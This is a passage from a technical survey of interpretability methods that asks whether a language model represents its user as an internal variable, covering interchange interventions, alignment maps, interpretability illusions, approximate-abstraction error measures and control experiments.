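logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z),   with β > 0
```

The logit is the log-odds. Each question has its own α and β, and "yes" becomes more likely than "no" when z passes the threshold logit⁻¹(−α/β).

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case, they collected 16 responses from the model, including stated probabilities, bets and practical decisions. They then estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Giving z two dimensions did not detectably improve the predictions.

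These beliefs were about patients, games and experiments, but the method would also apply to beliefs about the user. Let z be the model's estimate of the probability that the user is a child. Researchers could infer z from the reading level of one answer and the film recommended in another, then use it to predict the safety advice in a third. If adding a second dimension clearly improved the predictions, one number would not be enough to describe how the model treats its users.

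Whether the variable is a category or a probability also affects which results can rule it out. Suppose a chatbot suggests asking a parent whenever z is above 0.3, but uses a child's vocabulary only when z is above 0.7. A user who writes "I'm forty" in a child's slang might produce a z of 0.5, and would then get the advice to ask a parent in an adult's vocabulary. Neither "child" nor "adult" explains that answer, but a z of 0.5 does. So this mismatch, which revealed two registers in the invented network, is not enough to rule out a single variable. The opposite mismatch, a child's vocabulary without the advice to ask a parent, would rule one out in this chatbot, because z would have to be both above 0.7 and no higher than 0.3. In the network with two registers, the opposite mismatch occurs when a user writes "I'm eight" in an adult's slang.

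Smolin and Wilder inferred z entirely from behaviour. For users, behaviour alone would not show that the responses share a variable, since two separate mechanisms that respond to the same cues would produce matching responses. Smolin and Wilder present the behavioural test as a complement to work on activations, because it specifies the behaviour that researchers then have to locate inside the network. An interchange intervention could test whether changing z at one site changes all the responses that z predicts.

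### Evidence that one variable serves many tasks

Few experiments have tested one internal representation of a person on several different tasks. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, did so for gender, race and education in Gemma-2-9B, though the people were names and not users. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to attach a label to each, such as "female" or "Asian". They used the names to test whether the model recognises a group, and professions such as "nurse" to test for stereotypes, which they measured by how far the labels departed from an even split.

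They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected up to 100 features per layer, either by estimated effect on the output or by correlation with the labels, and set those features to zero. If the model used a single gender variable for both recognition and stereotyping, removing it should damage both.

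The results differed by attribute. Removing the features with the largest estimated effect on labelling names by gender reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% and improved name recognition by 0.8%. For race, the same procedure reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and recognition by 2.1%. Removing features correlated with race in the profession task instead reduced recognition by 14.5% and hardly reduced stereotyping. For the education that professions require, removing the features with the largest estimated effect increased bias by 75.5%, while removing correlated features reduced it by about 31%. Shan and Mueller conclude that bias arises from task-specific mechanisms rather than from a general marker for each group.

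This conclusion counts against a single demographic variable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. A 6.1% reduction leaves most of the gender stereotyping in place, so those features can't be its main source. The race result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose the race features for their effect on name recognition, yet removing them hardly affected it. The model may have several copies of the information, and ablation can then miss a variable that the model uses for both tasks. An interchange that replaced "female" with "male" in all the copies would be a more direct test.

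Steering along Fuentes and Mueller's general expertise direction changed both reading level and hiring rates, which suggests a common variable. But they also derived a separate hiring direction from pairs of relevant and irrelevant résumés. Steering away from the hiring direction reduced Llama-3-8B's hiring rate to 2.7%, compared with 41.2% for the general direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the general direction had the larger effect, reducing the rate from 78.4% to 52.7%, while the hiring direction reduced it from 78.2% to 71.4%.

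The unsteered runs make a common variable less plausible in Llama-3-8B. In these runs, the candidates the model rejected often scored higher on the general expertise direction than the ones it accepted, even though steering towards expertise made it hire more. Fuentes and Mueller found that it relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. The direction can therefore influence hiring without explaining how the model normally chooses. In the two Gemma models, accepted candidates scored higher on average.

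Their measure of reading level also illustrates the problem of the answer plan. It averages two formulas, one based on sentence length and word length and the other on sentence length and the share of uncommon words. Joining ten-word sentences into twenty-word ones, with the same vocabulary, raises the measure by about 2.2 points. An instruction to write longer sentences would raise it for any user, so steering that raises the reading level could be changing the style and not the model's estimate of the user's expertise.

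Fuentes and Mueller found that the user's race and gender changed the expertise score but mostly left the reading level of the answers unchanged. They interpret this as a hidden bias that tests of behaviour would miss. The changes in the score may have been too small to affect the answers, or reading level may be too coarse a measure to detect the effect. The score may also partly reflect something the model doesn't use when it chooses its words. A second output that depends on expertise in another way, such as which technical terms the answer leaves unexplained, would help distinguish these explanations.

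*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* divides what a model represents about its user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, with subcategories of each. It finds that user personas occupy coherent subspaces of a few dimensions, and argues against a single user direction. An activation's position along directions in these subspaces predicts whether the model refuses a prompt, and intervening along those directions shifts the user profile the model infers.

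A single variable can occupy several dimensions. For example, a variable with five age groups has five average activations, and the differences between them can span up to four dimensions. A causal model with separate variables is justified if researchers can set the parts independently, such as by replacing the intent with one from another conversation while leaving the inferred knowledge unchanged. The researchers also chose the four categories. Finding a subspace for each shows that the network distinguishes users in these respects, but another set of categories might fit just as well.

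### User states assembled for each request

So far, U has been a function of the conversation text alone, f(text), with no arrow from the request to the user variable. A system might instead assemble the information it needs about the user only when a request arrives. Li, Xiao and colleagues describe a personalised assistant as keeping a store of information about the user, S, and selecting or computing a state A from S and q for each request q. The answer depends on q and A. Different requests can lead to different states from the same store.

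Their definition concerns software with a memory, but a transformer could work in a similar way within a single conversation. The conversation text would be the store, and attention would gather the relevant cues at the tokens of the request. When a user asks for a film, the network might use the cues to compute a suitable age rating. When the same user asks about mortgages, it might compute how simply to write. Interchanges can distinguish this from two other possibilities:

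| How the network represents the user | Site before the request | Interchange between conversations with the same request | Interchange between conversations with different requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate, formed before the request | Exists | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same estimate, formed after each request | None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A different state for each kind of request | None | Succeeds | Fails |

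In the second row, the network keeps no estimate of the user between requests, but it still has a user variable. A causal model requires a variable to have a value in each run and to affect the answer in the same way across runs, but the value need not persist between messages. If inserting the activation from a child's film request into an adult's mortgage request makes the network explain mortgages as it would to a child, both requests use the same variable.

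In the third row's network, an age rating computed for a film request has no defined effect on an explanation of mortgages, so no single variable has the role of U. The network has a separate state for each kind of request, and each state is close to an answer plan. Researchers could describe this with a high-level model in which A depends on both the user cues and the request, and then claim a user variable only for one kind of request at a time. A study that tested only film requests couldn't distinguish this network from the other two, so researchers need pairs with different requests as well as outputs of different kinds.

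Researchers looking for a site before the request have to avoid mistaking a cue for an estimate. Replacing the activations at the words "I'm eight" would change the later answers in all three networks, because it removes evidence they would otherwise use. A site that holds an estimate should meet the source requirement across different kinds of cue.

The reasoning that some chatbots write out before they answer is another source of variation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. An estimate of the user could vary in the same way, so that a chatbot represents the author of one message as a child in one run and as an adult in the next. If so, f has to take the reasoning as part of its input,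 and researchers have to determine the user's value from the same run that supplies the activation.

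## How flexible the alignment map may be

Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates the activations before it swaps part of them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Researchers could use any invertible function φ, swap some of its outputs and then reverse it:

```
1. Compute φ(h_b) for the base and φ(h_s) for the source.
2. In φ(h_b), replace the coordinates for U with those from φ(h_s).
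3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result and let the network continue from there.
```

In DAS, φ is the rotation R. A more powerful φ could find a variable that the network stores in a form no rotation can separate, but it could also perform computations that the network doesn't perform.

Suppose the site covers a whole message at the first layer, where the activations hold little more than the words. They may encode "I'm eight" or a childish misspelling, but they contain no user variable. A powerful φ could detect all such cues and set one coordinate to "child" if it finds any. If researchers copy that coordinate into an adult's question about mortgages, φ⁻¹ has to produce activations that lead to an explanation suited to a child, which it could do by writing in the activations for "I'm eight". The interchange would succeed even though the user's age is a variable only in the map.

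### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable φ nearly always exists. The high-level model has to give the same answers as the network on unedited inputs, but its internal variables can be almost anything. For example, one variable could record whether the conversation has an odd or even number of letters. The model would give the network's usual answer if this record matches the text, and the answer for the other kind of user if it doesn't. The record always matches unless someone edits it, so this absurd model gives the network's answer on every unedited input, and the theorem applies to it.

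The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers are exact and not rounded as in a real computer.
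- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that makes the rest of the network produce it. Some networks could violate this in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.
- The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The unedited network performs the task correctly.

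The proof constructs φ one layer at a time:

1. Give each high-level variable that belongs to the layer one coordinate of φ, and leave at least one coordinate free.

2. Consider all the activations the network can reach at this layer before any edit there. There are only countably many of them but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each activation a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then works like a serial number that identifies the whole activation, and a lookup table can translate the serial number in U's coordinate into "child" or "adult".

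3. Swap U's coordinate. The result combines the source's serial number with the base's, which together determine the answer that the high-level model predicts.

4. If no unedited run produces this combination, φ⁻¹ is still free to send it anywhere. Choose an activation from which the rest of the network gives the predicted answer. The third assumption guarantees that there is one. Small changes to it leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably many others, and φ⁻¹ can always pick one that it hasn't used yet. This keeps φ invertible.

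5. Go on to the next layer. The free coordinate also holds a serial number, so no information about earlier variables is lost.

The inverse map therefore contains the correct answer to every interchange. This requires only that the network keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. With no limit on φ, a high-level model with a user variable and one with separate cues could both reach an IIA of 100% on the same chatbot, so we couldn't use the test to choose between them.

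Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training on a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see what training can find. The identity map swaps groups of neurons, and the linear map is the one used in DAS. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network that can be run backwards and whose capacity depends on its depth and width.

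They began with the object-matching task on which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had tested DAS, again with a small network. With linear maps, IIA for the high-level models that compare the objects within a pair fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network those comparisons were accessible. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where they were accessible. When they gave the network random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%.

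One high-level model, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments indicated that the network's activations did encode the first object, but that the RevNet was too small to use this information. The 50% result therefore may not reflect a general limit on what flexible maps can fit.

The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with public versions from every stage of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The high-level model has one internal variable, which records whether the two names, including the predicted one, repeat in the same order or in reverse. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The non-linear maps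 nevertheless aligned the high-level model with all four, and with random weights, IIA was 100% at every size.

These untrained models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. The result is also more troubling than the theorem, because the models can't complete the sentences correctly by themselves. Their ability to do so after an interchange must come largely from the trained map.

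Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached perfect only in the fully trained model.

IIA was calculated on sentences that weren't used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised the training pairs. But IIA was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A map for a user variable could likewise learn to handle "I'm eight" and "my teacher" in any conversation but fail on a cue that wasn't in its training data.

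Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss a variable that the network really uses, but if they allow more flexible maps, a high score may be weak evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear maps, but they acknowledge that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

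An alignment map restricted to be linear can still capture some curved representations. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which fits inside a two-dimensional subspace that a rotation can isolate.

### What it takes to implement a computation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see the theorem as a stronger version of an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that a physical object can trivially implement a program if any mapping from physical states to the program's states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have parts that correspond to the program's parts and affect one another in the same way. The theorem shows that this requirement doesn't solve the problem if researchers may redefine the parts however they like.

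Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements a high-level model if researchers can translate the network's variables into new ones with an invertible function, and then group the new variables into those of the high-level model. Whether a network meets this definition depends on which translations are allowed. As a minimal definition of implementation, they accept any class of translations, including non-linear ones, even though they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

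They do require the interventions to form what they call an intervention algebra. Roughly, this means interventions on different variables don't interfere with one another. Setting the user to "child" and then the request to "volcanoes" must have the same result as setting them in the opposite order. This requirement doesn't exclude the maps in the theorem, because every translation in their sense satisfies it.

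Their reason is that a causal explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and how to change the outcome. Even a very strange translation does this perfectly for every question we can answer with the high-level model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a circuit for the object-matching task. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, holds the final answer, which is computed directly from all four objects and copied to the output. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A translation can therefore turn the circuit into one that compares each pair separately. To change whether the first pair matches in the translated circuit, researchers have to fix D₁ in the original and also replace the function that computes D₂. Many people would say that the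 original circuit doesn't really compare the second pair. Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to ideas about what makes a good explanation, not to a failure of implementation.

This matters for claims about representation. Following Harding, they say that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong. They suggest that the site of a high-level variable gets its meaning from the variable's causal role. A site with the role of U would then represent the user's age. But if researchers allow more maps, more sites will qualify, and researchers will attribute more representations to the network.

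Whether an answer counts as a mistake depends on which high-level model researchers choose. Suppose a chatbot answers a formally written message from an eight-year-old as if it came from an adult. Researchers could say that the chatbot represents age and made a mistake, or that it represents whether the user writes like a child and was correct. The second description fits the behaviour better, so to call the answer a mistake, researchers have to prefer a high-level model that fits slightly less well, perhaps because it is simpler or predicts more.

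Geiger and colleagues impose stricter conditions on explanation than on implementation. Researchers observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour, tasks are open-ended, and further training may change what the system does. A good explanation should therefore predict new cases. Suppose a child has learned to compare shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that they judge whether things are the same. The child should then also be able to compare arrows. If they fail, the internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. Geiger and colleagues expect maps to support such predictions only if they pick out states that are native to how the system works. As evidence that linear maps can do this, they cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as versions with prices in Canadian dollars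 or Turkish lira.

The reply preserves the definition of implementation, but implementation in this minimal sense doesn't show that the network estimates the user variable U when nobody intervenes. Adding "I'm eight" to a message can make a chatbot address a child, and intervening on U through an unrestricted map may control the answer only in the same way, by adding the information inside the network.

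Prediction is a better standard because it can be tested, but it isn't sufficient. A map might generalise to new conversations because the map itself is good at judging age, as Garg's word-counting classifiers were. Geiger and colleagues also don't give a criterion for which maps are native to a network. They suggest that linear maps may be native, since later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract, but they expect the right restrictions to differ between systems and tasks.

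They also understate the practical problem when they say that multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn the maps in the theorem. This is true for the high-level model that stores the first object, but the RevNets that Sutter and colleagues trained were nearly perfect for the others.

### Inactive directions in a linear subspace

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an interchange in a linear subspace can create an "interpretability illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the argument, the edit changes the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the feature that researchers think they have found.

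A network with three activations is enough to produce the effect. Let u be −1 for an adult and +1 for a child:

```
h₁ = u    (later layers ignore it)
h₂ = 0    (inactive: the same in every conversation)
h₃ = u    (later layers use it)
y  = 2h₂ + h₃,   with a child's answer if y > 0
```

Suppose DAS selects the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The base is an adult's conversation, with activations (−1, 0, −1), and the source is a child's, with activations (1, 0, 1). The interchange along this direction adds (1, 1, 0) to the base, which gives (0, 1, −1). The output is then y = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the network gives a child's answer.

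The same calculation works for every pair, so IIA is 100%, even though h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ carries no information about the user. The edit uses the difference in h₁ to push h₂ away from zero, where it always stays in an ordinary conversation. The edit would work just as well if h₁ were an age estimate that the network never used and h₃ came directly from separate cues.

In a 2024 reply, according to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that these illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the edit rather than from a fundamental flaw, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the small network, for example, the chosen direction satisfies the interchange equality for every pair, so by that standard it does have the role of U. It is an illusion only if the variable must also be part of the route by which the network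 normally produces its answer.

A claim that a chatbot uses an estimate of its user is about that normal route, so the objection applies to it. Researchers can test for the problem by dividing the subspace and swapping each part separately. In the example, swapping h₁ alone changes nothing because later layers ignore it, and swapping h₂ alone changes nothing because it is zero in both conversations. These two change the answer only in combination, whereas swapping h₃ alone is enough to change it.

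### The size of the edit

An edit that activates an inactive direction takes the network outside its normal range, so it makes sense to limit the size of an edit. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) builds such a limit into its method. It uses only linear maps, partly because of the theorem and partly because the length of a linear edit can be compared with the changes an interchange makes.

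Their method learns a subspace from a list of possible answers and a rule for how an interchange should change them. It takes the expected answers from the model itself. A second component, the controller, can then request an answer without a source conversation by adding an edit ζ inside the subspace. They limit its length to c:

```
ζ ← ζ × min(1, c / ‖ζ‖)
```

They set c to a high quantile of the changes that real interchanges make at the same site. For a user variable, this would stop researchers from pushing the activations much further towards "child" than actual conversations with children do.

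Muratore and Mathis tested the method on multiple-choice questions with gemma-2-2b, where the variable was the position of the correct option. The controller produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time, but the same controller did so only 34.2% of the time in a random subspace of the same size. Its success therefore depended on the subspace, not just on having a trained controller.

They also measured side effects. In an addition task, they compared two versions of the controller, judging success only by which of two candidate sums the model made more likely. One version succeeded in 93.2% of cases but kept only 29% of the probability on those two sums, while the other succeeded in 77.3% and kept 66%. An edit to the user variable could similarly make a child's explanation more likely than an adult's while making both less likely than some unrelated reply. Comparing only the two explanations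 would not reveal this.

Limiting the edit's total length doesn't prevent the illusion in the small network. The edit (1, 1, 0) has a length of about 1.4, half the length of the full difference between the two conversations, (2, 0, 2). It is still abnormal because it changes h₂ from 0 to 1, and h₂ never varies otherwise. Researchers therefore have to compare the edit with normal variation in each direction separately. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that a high IIA doesn't guarantee that the subspace is the right one, citing Makelov and colleagues.

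### Controls for a user variable

Researchers once had the same debate about probes, since a sufficiently complex probe can learn a task by itself. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate never produced an agreed solution, but it did produce useful controls. For a user variable, researchers can repeat the search under three other conditions, with the same kind of map, the same number of dimensions and the same amount of training:

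| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A network with random weights | The map produces the result without anything the network has learned | The trained network holds the cues in a form that is easier for the map to combine |
| Shuffled attributes | The map memorises which conversations belong to which group | The map works out the real attribute from the cues |
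| Kinds of cue held out of training | The map recognises only the cues it was trained on | The map has learned a general way to judge age |

The untrained network should have the same architecture as the chatbot. It can't write coherent answers, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities of a few prepared answers. If IIA is as high in the untrained network as in the trained chatbot, the original result is not evidence about what the chatbot has learned. A lower score is reassuring but hard to interpret precisely, because networks also differ in how easily a map can control them. In the Pythia experiment, the two smallest models had lower IIA after full training than with random weights.

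A trained language model that gives children and adults the same answers would be a closer comparison. If the map makes this model adapt its answers to the user in the source input as successfully as it does with the chatbot, the adaptation comes from the map.

When the attributes are shuffled, each conversation keeps the same random label in every pair. To check whether the map has memorised these labels, researchers should test it on new pairs of the training conversations. New conversations are unsuitable because nothing in their text predicts their labels. If the map succeeds on the new pairs, it has enough capacity to store the labels one by one, and a high IIA with the real labels on the same conversations is then weak evidence that the model represents the attribute.

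Held-out cues are the most demanding of the three controls. Researchers should hold out cues in the base and the source separately, because the results can differ. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace on questions whose options were labelled with letters, then replaced some of the letters with digits. The interchange moved the answer to the right position in 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs when only the source had digits, but in only 45.3% to 49.3% when the base had them. The unedited model answered 95.0% of such questions correctly. The subspace held the position whichever labels the source used, but the model had another way to find the answer when the base used digits. In a test of a user variable, this pattern would mean that the site carries the variable when the new cue is in the source, but that the same cue in the base still influences the answer by another route.

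Researchers should also repeat the comparison with maps of increasing capacity. If a rotation works in the chatbot and fails in the untrained network, they have little reason to use a more powerful map. If only a deep RevNet works, and it works equally well in both networks, the experiment provides no evidence of a user variable. These checks apply to any trained map that changes activations, including the one that Holmov and colleagues use to write beliefs about the user into a model.

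## Partial and approximate abstractions

A chatbot responds to far more than the kind of user and the request, so no real network will match a user-and-request model on every pair. Under the exact definition, a single mismatch is enough to reject the model, so every chatbot would fail. Researchers therefore have to decide how to measure the mismatch and on which conversations they expect the model to hold, and either decision can change the result.

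### Worst cases and averages

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extend the definition to high-level models that are only roughly right. One of their examples is the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful for predicting and controlling them. They start from a distance d between two outcomes. In an interchange, one outcome is the edited network's answer and the other is the answer that the high-level model predicts:

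```
error(b, s) = d( τ_Y( N[S ← S(s)](b) ),  g( f(s), h(b) ) )
```

In the strictest version, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction if the error never exceeds a chosen limit α for any intervention and input. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition. Other versions average some of the errors before comparing them with α.

Suppose d is 0 if two answers fall into the same category and 1 if they don't. Researchers have ten source conversations with children and ten with adults, and they test each source on ten bases whose user is in the other age group. Nineteen sources succeed every time. The twentieth, from a child who never states an age, fails on five of its ten bases. The size of the error then depends on how the researchers combine the results:

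| How researchers combine the errors | Error |
|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | 2.5% |
| Average for each value of U, then take the worse value | 5% |
| Average for each source, then take the worst source | 50% |
| Take the worst pair | 100% |

IIA is 97.5% here, calculated as 1 minus the average error over all pairs. Beckers and colleagues define the other three measures. The source requirement depends on the worst source, but that source's errors barely lower IIA.

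For the second row of the table, researchers need the probability of each way of setting U to "child". Beckers and colleagues call these probabilities an intervention distribution. Someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that. Researchers could similarly give more weight to the ways children usually reveal their age. They would need data on real conversations, because they choose the proportions in an artificial test set themselves.

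The distance can vary with how serious an error is. In an answer meant for a child, it could count a slightly long sentence as 0.1 and an adult's dose of medicine as 1. Beckers and colleagues also define a measure that counts only errors of at least some size β, for researchers who mainly want to avoid serious ones. They leave the choice of distance open because it depends on the application. For example, a researcher who has no interest in gender can give errors about gender a weight of zero.

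### An objection to choosing a distance

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) object to letting researchers choose the distance, because they would have to decide how much each high-level variable matters when they have only just invented those variables. Rischel and Weichwald add that researchers who know what they want to use a model for can test it directly on that task. For example, researchers who want a model to give children safe medical advice can check its advice. A claim about a user variable isn't tied to a single task, so it needs a more general measure.

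Their alternative compares probability distributions. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the edited network or from the distribution that the high-level model predicts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is how many bits of information the answer gives about the result of the flip. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Rischel and Weichwald use its square root as the distance and take the largest value over all interventions.

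The distance between distributions can disagree with IIA. Suppose the high-level model predicts a child's vocabulary with a probability of 51%, and researchers calculate IIA from the most probable category. If the edited network uses a child's vocabulary 49% of the time, the interchange counts as a failure, even though the distance is only 0.02. If it does so 99% of the time, the interchange counts as a success, even though the distance is 0.48. The distance is the better measure for chatbots that sample their words, but estimating it takes many answers to each pair.

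The distance still depends partly on researchers' choices. They choose the categories, and merging two of them can reduce the distance but never increase it. Every pair of categories also counts as equally different, so a wrong dose counts as no worse than a long sentence.

The main advantage of the measure is that when researchers simplify a model in several steps, the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps. Rischel and Weichwald prove this, and use a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature to show that KL divergence can exceed that sum. One simplification removes the effect of the second air conditioner, and another then removes the effect of the first. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model predicts a temperature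 above the lowest value in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in only 0.01%. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

Researchers might simplify a chatbot in the same way, first to a model with the user's age in years and then to one with only "child" and "adult". IIA has a similar guarantee if they use the same pairs for both steps. If the first model fails on 5% of pairs and the second differs from the first on 10%, the second fails on at most 15%. But if only 20% of the pairs are informative, the second model could fail on three quarters of the informative pairs.

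An average also depends on the mix of conversations. Suppose a site has an IIA of 100% for stated ages and 20% for slang. If 90% of the test conversations contain stated ages and the rest contain slang, the overall IIA is 92%. If 90% of real conversations contain slang instead, it is 28%. Researchers who report only the 92% assume that real users resemble their test set. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) defines the error relative to a stated set of interventions and environments, where an environment is a probability distribution over the background conditions that feed into a model. The robust version averages the error over the interventions and takes the largest average across the environments.

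### How uninformative pairs inflate accuracy

A graded measure of causal abstraction consists of a distance, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. For IIA, the distance is 0 or 1, the distribution is the set of test pairs, and the statistic is the mean. The choice of pairs can greatly inflate IIA.

Suppose the base and source have the same kind of user in half of the pairs, and 60% of the requests in the other half get the same category of answer whoever asks. "What is the capital of France?" might be such a request. The high-level model then predicts no change in 50% + 30% = 80% of all pairs. If that model also predicts the unedited answers correctly, an edit that does nothing has an IIA of 80%.

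Now suppose researchers report an IIA of 90%. If the edit does no harm on the uninformative pairs, the calculation is:

```
IIA = 0.8 × success on uninformative pairs + 0.2 × success on informative pairs
0.9 = 0.8 × 1                              + 0.2 × 0.5
```

The interchange therefore works on only half of the pairs that can test the hypothesis. But the same 90% could come from success on every informative pair and on 87.5% of the others. In that case, the site reliably carries the user's age, but the edit also changes answers that should have stayed the same, perhaps because the site carries part of the request too. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the overall score, so they should report the success rate for each group of pairs.

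Even a score of 50% on the informative pairs may be no evidence for the abstraction. An edit that makes the model answer every user as if they were a child succeeds when the source is a child and the base is an adult, and fails when the roles are reversed. If the two directions are equally common, it scores 50%. Researchers should therefore separate the informative pairs by direction, and also by the kind of cue in the base and the source. The network with two registers had an IIA of 75% overall but 0% on informative pairs in which both users wrote slang.

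A random sample usually has too few informative pairs to test each combination of base and source cues separately. The six kinds of cue that Weeber and colleagues compared give 36 combinations. If 20% of 1,000 random pairs are informative, each combination gets five or six of them on average, before any division by direction. Researchers therefore have to construct the informative pairs deliberately.

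### Three ways to be partial

Instead of accepting errors everywhere, researchers can claim that the high-level model holds only in part. They can restrict the inputs, the variables or the outputs:

| Restriction | Example of a claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The model fits English conversations of up to three messages | Whether the network uses the same variable in other conversations |
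| Variables | One site holds the user's age | Where the network represents the request, and whether expertise has its own site |
| Outputs | The user's age determines the reading level | Whether it also determines film choice and safety advice |

A claim about one output is the hardest to interpret, because a site that controls only the reading level could hold a plan for the answer rather than information about the user. Leaving out variables is less of a problem. When researchers remove a variable from a causal model, they connect its causes directly to its effects, and the rest of the model can still be correct. But if they remove the user variable U, only an arrow from the text to the answer remains. That model fits every chatbot, and it doesn't explain how any of them produces its answers.

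### Finding where the abstraction holds

Researchers can also use interchanges to find the inputs on which a causal model holds. In their 2021 experiments on sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues built a graph of 1,000 examples for each proposed site. They connected two examples if the interchange succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest clique (a group in which every example connects to every other), on which the abstraction is exact.

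In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues turn this into a diagnostic method. They look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs connect, which allows for a few accidental failures. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Their first test used GPT-2 small, which they trained on a logic task where the answer was "true" if conditions A and B were both true, or if condition C was true. They searched for a site that held the final answer and found one with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph showed why the score was middling. In the group where the site worked, A and B were almost never both true, so the answer depended only on C. A site that held C could therefore pass as holding the answer, just as a record of stated ages can pass as a user variable. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable,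 found a site for it and repeated the process until they had recovered the whole computation.

The second test prompted Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the statement in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of prompts connected. The hypothesis held when the answer was in one of the first three statements or the last one, and failed for those in between. Selecting new prompts by this rule gave an IIA of 90%. Selecting them with a classifier that used the model's internal features gave 98%, so the boundary between success and failure probably depends on more than position in the list.

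The third test is closer to the problem with users. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from its country, continent and other attributes in Llama-3.1-8B. The subspace they trained had an IIA of only 14.3% on new examples. The graph contained two dense groups with an IIA of around 98%, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language between two cities in the same group shouldn't change the answer, so an edit that did nothing would also succeed. The high scores within the groups therefore don't count against Li and colleagues' conclusion that the subspace does not faithfully represent language in general.

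Suppose researchers repeat this with 500 conversations with children and 500 with adults, and every request has a different answer for each age group. A site with no effect on the chatbot would still produce two perfect groups of 500, one of children and one of adults, so a group is evidence for a user variable only if it contains both.

Even then, the group's boundary can be misleading. In the network with two registers, with R1 as the site, the largest perfect group contains every user who states an age and every adult who uses slang. It excludes only the children who use slang. R1 is empty for both the adults and the children who use slang, but interchanges with the adults succeed because the network treats a user as an adult when both registers are empty. Researchers might therefore wrongly conclude that R1 holds the age of every user except the excluded children.

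### Different models for different inputs

When a high-level model fails on some inputs, researchers can use a different one for those inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) defines an operation that combines several causal models into one that has different internal variables for different inputs. For some inputs, the combined model has no internal variables.

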